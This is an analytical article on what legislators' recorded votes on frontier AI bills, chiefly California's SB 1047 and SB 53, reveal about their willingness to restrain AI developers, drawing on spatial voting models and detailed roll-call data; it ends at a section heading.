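# What Legislators' Votes on Frontier AI Bills Reveal About Their Willingness to Restrain AI Developers

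## What a recorded vote can and cannot show

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define them by computing power, cost or revenue. Since 2024, American legislators have cast a handful of roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name, on measures about these companies. California's legislature voted on SB 1047, a bill on developers' duties to prevent catastrophic harm, and a year later on SB 53, which dealt mostly with disclosure. New York's legislature voted on the RAISE Act, and Illinois's voted on SB 315, which leading AI companies supported. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. None of these chambers has voted on pausing or capping the training of AI models.

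Legislators' votes are some evidence of how willing they are to restrain AI developers. Restraint here means any legal limit on what a developer may train or release, from a weak one, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, to a halt in training, which is about the strongest limit possible. A vote seems to be better evidence than a speech because it counts towards making law. But a member can vote yes for many reasons, and political scientists have spent decades working out which of these they can distinguish using voting records.

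### How a bill becomes law

Bills follow much the same route in California, New York and Illinois. A member introduces a bill in one chamber, a committee on the subject considers it, a second committee may review its cost, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first chamber must accept the changes in a concurrence vote, so its members can vote on two versions of the same bill. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and the legislature can override a veto if enough members vote to do so. New York's governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature then passes a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites the new law.

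To pass in any of the three states, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all members, not just those present, so a member who stays away has the same effect as one who votes no. California's record lists such a member under "no vote recorded".

In Congress, a major House bill usually needs the Rules Committee to set the terms of debate before it can reach the floor, and most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Members can also vote on an amendment that removes one part of a large bill. Both chambers pass much of their business by voice vote, without recording names, unless a fifth of the members present ask for a recorded vote.

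### From shoppers to legislators

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal had great influence at the time, but economists have largely not followed it in that radical form. A milder version treats a preference as a state of mind and a choice as evidence for it. In this sense, a "revealed preference" is a preference inferred from what someone chooses among real options rather than from what they say.

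A shopper who buys pears when apples cost the same has chosen from a full shelf, pays for the pears and takes them home. A legislator votes yes or no on a bill that a sponsor wrote, committees amended and leaders scheduled. That vote usually doesn't decide the outcome. If a bill is going to pass by fifty votes, one member can switch sides and change only their own record. Because that record is public, the member is also choosing what appears beside their name, and may care about that rather than which law results.

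The method still has some use. In *Rationalizable voting*, Kalandrakis (2010) worked out when a list of yes-or-no votes is consistent with a well-behaved set of preferences, and what limits such a list puts on where the voter's favourite policy can lie. A simple model shows that these limits can be quite loose.

### The midpoint rule

Political scientists often picture a policy question as a line. Each legislator has a favourite spot on it, the ideal point, and likes a policy less the further it lies from that spot. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, uses a standard version in which a legislator with ideal point x gets a satisfaction of −(x − θ)² from a policy at θ, plus a random term for everything the line leaves out. Ignore the random term for now. Let q be the status quo, the law that stays in force if the bill fails, and let b be a stricter bill. A sincere legislator votes yes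 when the bill lies closer to x than the status quo does:

(x − b)² < (x − q)²

Multiply out, cancel x² and rearrange, and the condition becomes 2x(b − q) > b² − q². Dividing by 2(b − q), which is positive, leaves

x > (q + b)/2.

A yes vote shows that the legislator's ideal point lies above the midpoint between current law and the bill, but not how far above.

Take a scale from 0, no rules for frontier developers, to 10, a halt to frontier training. (Nobody has measured where real bills fall on such a scale, and the numbers are only for illustration.)

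| Status quo | Bill | A sincere yes shows an ideal point | A sincere no shows an ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | above 1 | below 1 |
| 0 | 6 | above 3 | below 3 |
| 2 | 6 | above 4 | below 4 |
| 0 | 10 | above 5 | below 5 |

A modest bill might require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A legislator who wants exactly that would vote yes, but so would one who wants a pause and will accept a weaker measure, so a yes vote doesn't show which policy the legislator prefers. Even a yes vote on a complete halt would show only that the legislator prefers a halt to no rules at all. Someone who ideally wants strict regulation short of a halt could vote the same way.

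Finding an upper limit on how much restraint a legislator wants requires a no vote on a stronger bill. A member who votes yes on the bill at 2 and no on the bill at 6, with no rules in force at either vote, has an ideal point between 1 and 3. If a legislature votes only on bills around 2, its records can't establish an upper limit for members who vote yes, however many votes it takes.

The arithmetic also assumes symmetry, meaning that a rule one unit too strict is exactly as bad as a rule one unit too lax. Suppose a member's ideal point is 0.8 but they consider laxity three times as bad as excess strictness. Their loss is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 under the status quo at 0 and only 1.2 under the bill at 2, so they vote yes even though their ideal point is below the supposed minimum of 1. Kalandrakis's *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points* proves more generally that without symmetry or some similar restriction,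 and without outside information on where the alternatives lie, voting records cannot locate legislators' ideal points, no matter how many votes there are. For AI bills, this means that somebody has to read the text and judge how strict it is.

Identifying the status quo also takes judgement, because legislators compare a bill with what they expect to happen if it fails, which may not be the law as it stands. A member with an ideal point of 0.5 would sincerely prefer no rules to a bill at 2, but would have reason to support that bill if they expected its defeat to lead to a bill at 6 next year. Conversely, a member who wants a great deal of restraint may vote no in the hope of something stronger.

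Ramey's model treats party pressure as an extra term added to one side of the comparison. The member at 0.5 gets −2.25 from the bill at 2 and −0.25 from the status quo, so voting no is better by 2. If pleasing party leaders is worth more than 2 to this member, the member votes yes with the same ideal point.

### How far one vote shifts the odds

A yes vote rarely proves anything by itself. The usual measure of its strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a legislator who wants restraint would vote yes, divided by the probability that one who does not would vote yes. Multiplying the odds, before the vote, that a legislator wants restraint by this ratio gives the odds after it.

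Suppose 90% of the members who want restraint vote for a bill, and 30% of those who do not. A yes vote is then 3 times as likely from a member who wants restraint as from one who does not, so an observer who began at even odds about a particular member should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, on seeing a yes. This ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. If every Democrat voted yes and every Republican voted no, an observer who already knew a member's party would learn nothing more about that member from the vote.

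Suppose a chamber of 100 votes 99 to 1 for a measure, and half the members do not want restraint. At most one of those 50 voted no, so at least 49 of them, or 98%, voted yes. The probability of a yes from the other half cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio is at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A yes vote therefore raises a 50% probability that a member wants restraint to at most 50.5%. In general, if a share s of the chamber does not want restraint and a smaller share n votes no, the ratio for a yes is at most 1/(1 − n/s). If 30 members of the same chamber vote no, this limit rises to 2.5. If nobody votes no, the ratio is exactly 1, and a yes vote does not help distinguish members who want restraint from those who don't.

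A near-unanimous vote can still be informative about the chamber. If all 99 voted sincerely, they all lie on the same side of the midpoint, but the vote doesn't show which of them would go further.

The standard statistical methods discard near-unanimous votes because such votes do little to distinguish one legislator from another. NOMINATE, the best-known method for placing members of Congress on a left-right scale, uses who votes with whom across many roll calls. It leaves out roll calls with less than 2.5% of the vote on the losing side, which excludes the Senate's 99–1 vote. A common software version also drops any legislator with fewer than 20 votes, which would rule out a scale built from frontier AI bills alone.

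James Snyder and Tim Groseclose reasoned that members are freer to follow their own views on lopsided votes, because party leaders have little reason to pressure them when the result is not in doubt. In *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (1997), they used votes on which more than 65% of the chamber took one side to estimate what members wanted, then looked for departures from those estimates on close votes. They found strong evidence of party pressure in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the House after the Second World War, this pressure appeared especially often on procedural votes, such as votes to cut off debate.

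Critics replied that lopsided votes would give poor estimates of moderates' positions, because such votes mostly separate extremists from everyone else. Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, answered that voting is random enough that moderates often join the extremists on the losing side, so the votes carry some information about moderates too. Ramey objects instead that nobody can know whether leaders really are indifferent to lopsided votes. He measures what leaders care about by whether they gave a floor speech taking a position, which Republican leaders in the House did on about 4.7% of roll calls and Democratic leaders on 5.9%. The roll calls with these speeches were more concentrated on final passage than those identified by other measures of party influence.

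Both sides of this dispute can average over many votes. For a single AI bill that passes by a wide margin, the argument from weak party pressure makes it somewhat more plausible that members voted as they wished, but it does not help distinguish among members who voted the same way.

### Voting for an audience

Recorded votes are public, which gives members a motive that the spatial model leaves out. Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a book on how the wish for re-election shapes what members do, calls it position taking, or making a public judgement on something that people in politics care about. A roll-call vote is one way to do this. Mayhew describes the position taker as "a speaker rather than a doer", who does not need to bring anything about. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) quotes Mayhew's statement that politicians often "get rewarded for taking positions rather than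 achieving effects".

Even on this account, votes are better evidence than talk. Mayhew reported that a congressional office facing a controversial issue would prepare two form letters, one for constituents on each side. Members can also obscure their position when they vote, for instance by voting one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way on final passage, but they have much less room to do so. Mayhew also thought that most individual roll calls get little reaction from constituents. Those who notice are organised groups that score members' votes and reward or punish them. For a technical bill on AI developers, the audience that matters to members may well be a few companies, unions and advocacy groups, with most voters unaware that a vote took place.

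Position taking affects the likelihood ratio by changing how often indifferent or reluctant members vote yes. When their audience likes the bill, these members have good reason to vote for it, which moves the ratio towards 1. A yes vote that angers donors or party leaders is much harder to explain unless the member wants the bill to pass. An expected veto makes a yes vote weaker evidence, because a member can please supporters with little risk that the bill will become law.

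*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that legislators vote mainly for show. Matsusaka compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in 10 states with the results of referendums in the legislators' own districts. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, and their ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinions did. Competitive elections, media attention and party pressure were not reliably associated with how often legislators matched their districts. Those factors would probably matter more if legislators mostly followed opinion in their districts.

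That supports reading votes as sincere in a broad sense, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect views about AI. A legislator who generally favours regulating large companies may sincerely vote for an AI bill on that ground alone, without having any opinion on how dangerous frontier models are.

### The bills that leaders hold back

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's work on the US House is the fullest treatment of agenda control, the power to decide which proposals get a vote. In *Setting the Agenda*, they argue that a majority party has little need to make its members vote together if it can keep unwelcome questions off the floor. They were responding to scholars who had long argued that American parties were weak because they could not make their members do so. To block a proposal, a committee chair can decline to hold a hearing, a committee can vote against sending the bill on, the Rules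 Committee can refuse to set terms for debate, and the Speaker can delay. In principle a majority of the House can overrule each of these moves, but Cox and McCubbins assume that doing so takes so much time and effort that the blocking usually works.

Suppose a chamber's median member has an ideal point of 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, and no rules are in force, which puts the status quo at 0. Two bills are introduced, one at 2 and one at 6. Either would beat the status quo, because the midpoints between the status quo and the bills are 1 and 3, both below 4. If a chair holds back the stronger bill and the chamber passes the weaker one, the recorded vote shows only that a majority of members have ideal points above 1, which would also be true if the median were 1.5.

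California has an unusually open version of this power. *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (Kousser, 2010) describes how it worked at the time. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee placed every bill that would cost the state $150,000 or more a year in what legislators call the Suspense File. Shortly before the deadline, party leaders met the committee's chair and staff and decided which of a hundred or more bills would get a vote, and the rest died without one. Leaders could also demand amendments before releasing a bill, and they removed committee members who resisted.

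Kousser, Cox and McCubbins used the cost threshold to test how this affected the voting record. In the Assembly's 1993–94 session, 14% of the bills that bypassed the File passed with mostly right-of-centre support, despite opposition from the Democratic leadership's allies, compared with 8% of the bills that leaders had released from it. Members also looked more polarised on the released bills, since moderates had fewer chances to side with the other party. Kousser concedes that costly and cheap bills may differ in other ways, though matching bills by committee and type of cost gave similar results. In 1988, Colorado voters took away leaders' power to kill bills without a vote, and more cross-party coalitions formed in the next session.

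The strength of agenda control varies by state. Shor and Kistner found that in Texas about 1 in 20 floor votes passed a measure against the wishes of most of the majority party, which is known as a roll. Cox and McCubbins had cited the tiny number of rolls in the US House as evidence that its leaders control the agenda. *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* disputes this inference, arguing that the rates are roughly what chance would produce and that a majority party may sometimes arrange to lose a vote for strategic reasons. This is a serious objection to using roll rates as proof, but it does not affect the plainer evidence from California, where leaders routinely held bills back.

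### Votes without names

Some votes leave no record of how each legislator voted. In *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020) reviewed the rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 72% of them, the normal voting method for most business was not a roll call, and only 12% used roll calls for everything. Even in five chambers where a single member could demand a recorded vote, members did so on fewer than 1% of votes on average.

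Recorded votes may be a skewed sample. *Off the Record* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2006) raised this concern about the European Parliament, where only 173 of 2,405 votes in 1999–2000 were roll calls. *Legislative voting behavior, seen and unseen* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hug) argued that the decision to request a roll call may depend on what scholars want to measure, such as party unity. Records from the Swiss lower house allow a direct check because they include votes that members expected to stay unpublished. Parties were less united on those votes.

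Ainsley and colleagues then tested whether the problem would disappear if everyone voted sincerely. They simulated legislatures of 100 sincere voters who request a roll call only when it would make their own party look more united than the other. Estimates of members' ideal points and of party unity were still inaccurate when a realistic share of votes was recorded.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who developed NOMINATE, dismissed the objection for the US Congress as "logically correct but empirically irrelevant", because roll calls there cover such a wide mixture of questions. That is a fair defence of a scale built from hundreds of votes, but it doesn't apply to conclusions drawn from one or two votes on a single subject.

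Selection is less of a problem for the state AI bills in one respect, because the constitutions of California, New York and Illinois require a recorded vote on final passage. It still happens earlier, through private negotiations over the text and decisions about which bills advance.

Missing votes raise a related problem. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl warn in *No News Is News* against treating them as random, because a member under competing pressures, for example from party leaders and constituents, may prefer not to vote. In California, not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it leaves no recorded "no" for opponents to quote. Some members listed under "no vote recorded" on an AI bill will have been ill or out of the building, and others will have been in the chamber and chosen not to vote.

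## California's SB 1047: votes on duties to prevent catastrophic harm

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from contributing to disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. Both chambers passed the final text that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The votes are more informative than most in the California legislature because the bill could have kept a model off the market and an unusual number of Democrats refused to support it.

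### What the bill required

*SB 1047* (2024), from the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters, reproduces the legislature's analyses and roll calls. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Encode Justice, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, said no public model was yet that large.

The developer's duties were based on the term "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June, lists the routes to such a harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a model acting by itself in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it.

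Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it with cybersecurity measures, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have to test whether it could cause a critical harm or materially help someone else to cause one, keep the results, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and the Attorney General could sue for penalties and court orders.

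The conditional ban on release makes SB 1047 a stronger restraint than a disclosure law, though far weaker than a halt. A developer that had done its tests and found no unreasonable risk could release its model without anyone's permission. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed this, telling members that the bill did not create a licensing system or ban models for their size. They added that its requirements were "not onerous" and that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the committee that the requirements were vague, possibly infeasible, and would make the AI business in California "too risky".

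How strict a member believed the bill to be affects how to read their vote, because the midpoint between current law and the bill depends on that belief. A member who trusted the committee's staff thought they were voting for a light measure, so their aye is evidence that they would accept light measures.

Members might also have supported the bill for other reasons, such as its protections for whistleblowers or its provision to start planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised CalCompute even though it opposed the bill.

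### How the text changed before the floor votes

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written for an April hearing, describes a stricter bill than the one that reached Newsom.

| | March | Early July | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | No start while an unreasonable risk remained | Safeguards and shutdown capability first | Safeguards and shutdown capability first |
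| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a new board | The board, with no division |
| Yearly outside audits | No fixed date | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Nine Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee voted for the March version and nobody voted against it. That version barred a developer from starting to train certain models while an unreasonable risk remained, a stronger limit on training than anything in the final text. The vote is weak evidence that the members supported that limit, because a committee vote in April moves a bill along and members expect its author to keep changing it.

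The biggest changes came in August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its Suspense File of costly bills. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications and accredited auditors. They replaced certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance. They also changed developers' duty from providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, as in the June text, to taking "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law.

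Several parties wanted these changes. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked Wiener to drop the division and narrow the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The trade associations had complained that developers could face criminal liability. Cost was also a consideration. The state agency that would have housed the division estimated that it and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and California had a large budget deficit. Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers", although the amendments also brought the audits forward by two years.

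Because of these changes, the Assembly's floor vote can't show how many members would have accepted a new regulator. The Senate had already voted on both the division and the perjury clause in May, when it passed an earlier version of the bill.

### The roll calls

| Date (2024) | Vote | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 11 | 0 | 5 |
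| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | **Senate floor** | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 28 August | **Assembly floor** | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| 29 August | **Senate floor, concurrence** | 30 | 9 | 1 |

LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) also lists a 7–0 vote on 6 May, but that vote only placed the bill on the Senate's own Suspense File.

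The official Assembly vote was 48–16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). News reports give lower counts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) has 41–7, Benton Institute's *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom* has 41–9, and Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) has 45–15. Assembly members can add their votes later the same day if the outcome doesn't change, so early counts miss some votes.

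The early counts are still of some interest because 41 ayes is exactly what a bill needs to pass the 80-seat Assembly. If the reports are right, seven ayes and at least seven noes came in after the bill had enough votes to pass, so those 14 or more members were deciding only what their own records would show.

### Senators who moved against a weaker bill

The Senate voted in May and again in August, and the same 29 senators voted aye both times. Most of the others moved towards opposition. Of the seven who had not voted in May, six voted no in August and one, the Democrat Ben Allen, voted aye. Josh Becker, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, a Republican, switched from aye to no. Dave Min, a Democrat, went from aye to not voting.

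Fixed preferences about AI policy don't explain these switches well. Apart from the audits, the August bill was closer to current law than the May bill, which lowers the midpoint between the bill and current law. A senator who sincerely preferred the May version to no law should therefore have preferred the August version too. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat in the Assembly, also switched, voting for the stricter bill in committee in June and against the weaker one on the floor.

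Opposition to the bill had grown since the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing listed nine opponents, all business associations. The floor analysis of 28 August listed more than 150, most of them start-ups, along with the start-up investor Y Combinator and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. The number of listed supporters rose only from 41 to 43. Senators may have learned something from the new opponents about what the bill would do, or they may have wanted to avoid angering them, and the roll calls are consistent with either explanation.

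Party also explains part of the shift. In May, two of the Senate's eight Republicans voted aye, one voted no and five did not vote. By late August there were nine Republicans, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had just left the Democrats to join them, and eight of the nine voted no.

### The Assembly vote by party

The official roll call lists names without parties, so the party labels here come from another roll call on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. Seven Democrats voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted aye.

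Whether this was a lot of dissent depends on how California legislators usually vote. In 2024 CalMatters examined more than a million votes that sitting members had cast since 2017. On average, Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time and had no vote recorded 4.5% of the time, so they voted "aye" about 95% of the time. *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*, CalMatters' update covering 2025, gives the same figure for ayes. Republicans voted "no" 21% of the time and had no vote recorded about 12% of the time.

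| | Aye | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 Democrats on SB 1047 | 46 (74%) | 7 (11%) | 9 (15%) |
| Democrats' usual rate | about 95% | under 1% | 4.5% |
| 17 Republicans on SB 1047 | 2 (12%) | 9 (53%) | 6 (35%) |
| Republicans' usual rate | about 67% | 21% | about 12% |

If the 62 Democrats had voted at their usual rates, about 59 would have voted aye, three would have missed the vote and probably none would have voted no. The bill got 13 fewer Democratic ayes than that. It passed with seven votes to spare, a fairly close result despite the three-to-one margin among those voting. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that the bill "squeaked by", which is more accurate than the final tally suggests.

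If each Democrat had an independent 1% chance of voting no, about three roll calls in a million would have seven or more Democratic noes. That figure overstates how unusual the vote was, because members influence one another and the 1% is an average over many uncontroversial bills. Other votes from the same day are a fairer comparison. The California State Assembly passed more than 50 bills on 28 August before it reached SB 1047, and none drew more than three Democratic noes.

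One of those bills, a land-use measure called SB 1418, got 42 Democratic ayes, fewer than SB 1047. But only three Democrats voted against it, while 15 who were in attendance that day did not vote, which is how Democrats in Sacramento normally withhold support. On SB 1047, seven Democrats voted no and seven who were in attendance did not vote, so the open opposition was more unusual than the lack of support.

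These figures also limit what a Democrat's aye reveals. Fourteen of 60 Democrats withheld their ayes, counting missing votes as noes and excluding two members who were ill. If half of the 60 did not want the kind of restraint in SB 1047, at least 16 of those 30 still voted aye, because only 14 Democrats withheld their ayes. The likelihood ratio for an aye is then at most 30/16, or about 1.9, so an aye would raise a 50% probability that the member wanted such restraint to at most 65%. On an ordinary bill, where about three of the 60 withhold their ayes, the same calculation gives a ratio of at most 1.1 and a probability of at most 53%. The SB 1047 vote is therefore much more informative than a typical one, but an aye still leaves considerable doubt about whether the member wanted such restraint.

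Mike Fong, Pilar Schiavo and Lisa Calderon all voted aye on SB 1047, as they almost certainly would have done whatever they thought of AI. When CalMatters looked at Fong's record, he had cast more than 6,000 votes without a no and had missed only 25. Schiavo had never voted no in more than 2,000 opportunities, and Calderon had voted no once in almost 9,000 votes.

A no from a Democrat is much stronger evidence of a real objection, though how strong depends on the member here too. Bains was the only Democrat to vote against Newsom's 2023 bill on oil companies' profits, and Democrats briefly took away one of her committee seats in response. She dissents more readily than most, so her no on SB 1047 is somewhat less surprising than the other six.

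### The fifteen who did not vote

The California State Assembly's journal for the day lists leaves of absence and the members who answered the morning roll call, which helps distinguish members who were absent from those who abstained.

Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, both Democrats, were on sick leave. CalMatters later reported that Ortega was recovering from surgery and that Cervantes had fallen ill after the Democratic National Convention. Ortega had voted for the bill in committee in June, so she would probably have supported it on the floor.

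The other 13 had answered the roll call that morning. All 13 are also recorded as voting for the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, each of which passed 77–0. Stephanie Nguyen, a Democrat, was presiding while the Assembly took up SB 1047, and she had voted on other bills from the chair that day. Most or all of the 13 very likely chose not to vote.

- The seven Democrats were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua.
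- The six Republicans were Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey.

Members have given CalMatters different reasons for abstaining. Essayli, who had the highest rate of missing votes in the legislature, called abstaining "a polite 'no'" and said Democrats punish people who vote no outright. Gallagher, the Republican leader, said Democrats shut his party out of negotiations, so Republicans may share a bill's aim without trusting its wording. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic member, said some abstainers want the bill's author to come and offer them something.

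None of them was talking about SB 1047, but the committee records suggest that "polite no" fits many of the Republicans. Five Assembly Republicans had declined to vote on the bill in at least one committee, and all five voted no on the floor. Whether it fits the Democrats is less clear. Carrillo and Villapudua had voted for the bill in the Appropriations Committee only 13 days earlier. Jackson told CalMatters that legislators need to give clear yes or no votes even when it upsets people, and he abstained only about 2.5% of the time, so his missing vote was unusual for him.

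### Lobbying and the floor debate

The leading developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. In the week before the Assembly vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs (letter quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, wrote two days before the vote that California should probably pass the bill. Members who wanted to restrain developers while staying on good terms with the industry could point to Anthropic and Musk.

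Opposition from Democrats in Congress made it easier for state legislators to vote against the bill. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other House Democrats wrote to Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Supporters included former researchers at OpenAI and Google, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* noted, along with AI safety organisations and some unions.

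The Assembly's discussion and vote took about 15 minutes at most, by the journal's timings. Mathis, one of the two Republicans in favour, argued for guardrails to keep developers responsible, and ABC News quotes him as wanting Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something". This is a rare case of a member saying roughly how much regulation he wanted, and he wanted little. His aye is recorded the same way as that of a member who wanted to go much further.

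Mathis, Waldron and Scott Wilk, the only Republican senator to vote aye in August, were all leaving the legislature that year. They had less to lose than their colleagues by breaking with their party, which makes it more likely that they voted as they wished.

### Other explanations for the votes

Democrats often support one another's bills as a courtesy, so some of the 46 ayes could reflect loyalty to Wiener. According to the California State Assembly's journal, the chamber passed two of his other bills the same afternoon. All 60 Democrats in attendance voted for SB 957, on collecting data about patients, and 57 of them voted for SB 966, on companies that manage prescription drug benefits. All seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047 supported both, so their objection was to the bill rather than to Wiener. These votes don't show how many of the ayes on SB 1047 were courtesies.

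Most of SB 1047's opponents supported other AI regulation. Earlier that day, the Assembly had voted 73–0 for SB 942, which required some AI companies to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content, and 75–0 for SB 892, on standards for AI that the state buys. Of the 16 members who opposed SB 1047, 14 voted for both, and the other two, Bains and the Republican Jim Patterson, voted on neither. The votes place those 14 members' willingness to regulate AI somewhere between the two milder bills and SB 1047, but only loosely, because labelling content and preventing catastrophes are different subjects, and a member could care about only one.

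Local industry only partly explains the votes. Low and Becker, who both voted no, represented Silicon Valley, and Low's district included Cupertino and Sunnyvale. But Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voted aye, as did Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto. The other Assembly Democrats who voted no represented places such as Bakersfield, Sacramento, Anaheim and the San Fernando Valley. Technology companies can influence members from anywhere in the state, through donations or warnings about jobs and tax revenue.

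Ambition for higher office may have influenced some votes. Many of California's House Democrats opposed the bill, which gave candidates hoping to join them a reason not to support it. Among the legislators running for the US House that November, Low and Luz Rivas voted no, Min did not vote in August, and Laura Friedman voted aye, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

Finally, members may have expected a veto. Bloomberg Law reported that Newsom had said he did not want to overregulate the AI industry, and both Amodei and the House Democrats addressed their letters to him, which suggests that they thought his decision was open. A Democrat who disliked the bill could therefore have voted for it and left Newsom to stop it. It is unknown how many of the 46 members who voted aye did this. The 14 Democrats who attended that day but withheld their votes did not, so they either thought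 the bill might become law or wanted its opponents to see where they stood.

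## California's SB 53: votes on a disclosure bill a year later

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The final version requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not ban them from releasing a dangerous model. The legislature passed it in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Fifty-five members of the Assembly were in office for the floor votes on both bills, so their votes show how the same people responded to a stronger and a weaker proposal from the same author.

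### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing the day before the floor vote, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

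A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only if a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

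The bill sets no standard for what the framework must say. The developer writes the framework and must follow it, but can later weaken it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law therefore mostly holds developers to limits they have set for themselves.

The other duties are more specific:

- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases one. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.
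- **Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law.
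- **Penalties.** The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

Like SB 1047, the bill also starts planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

SB 53 drops most of what made SB 1047 controversial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main omissions, including the shutdown capability, the safeguards required before training, the yearly outside audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations could reach 30%. For a model that cost $100 million, those limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to face the bill's main duties.

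### The governor's working group

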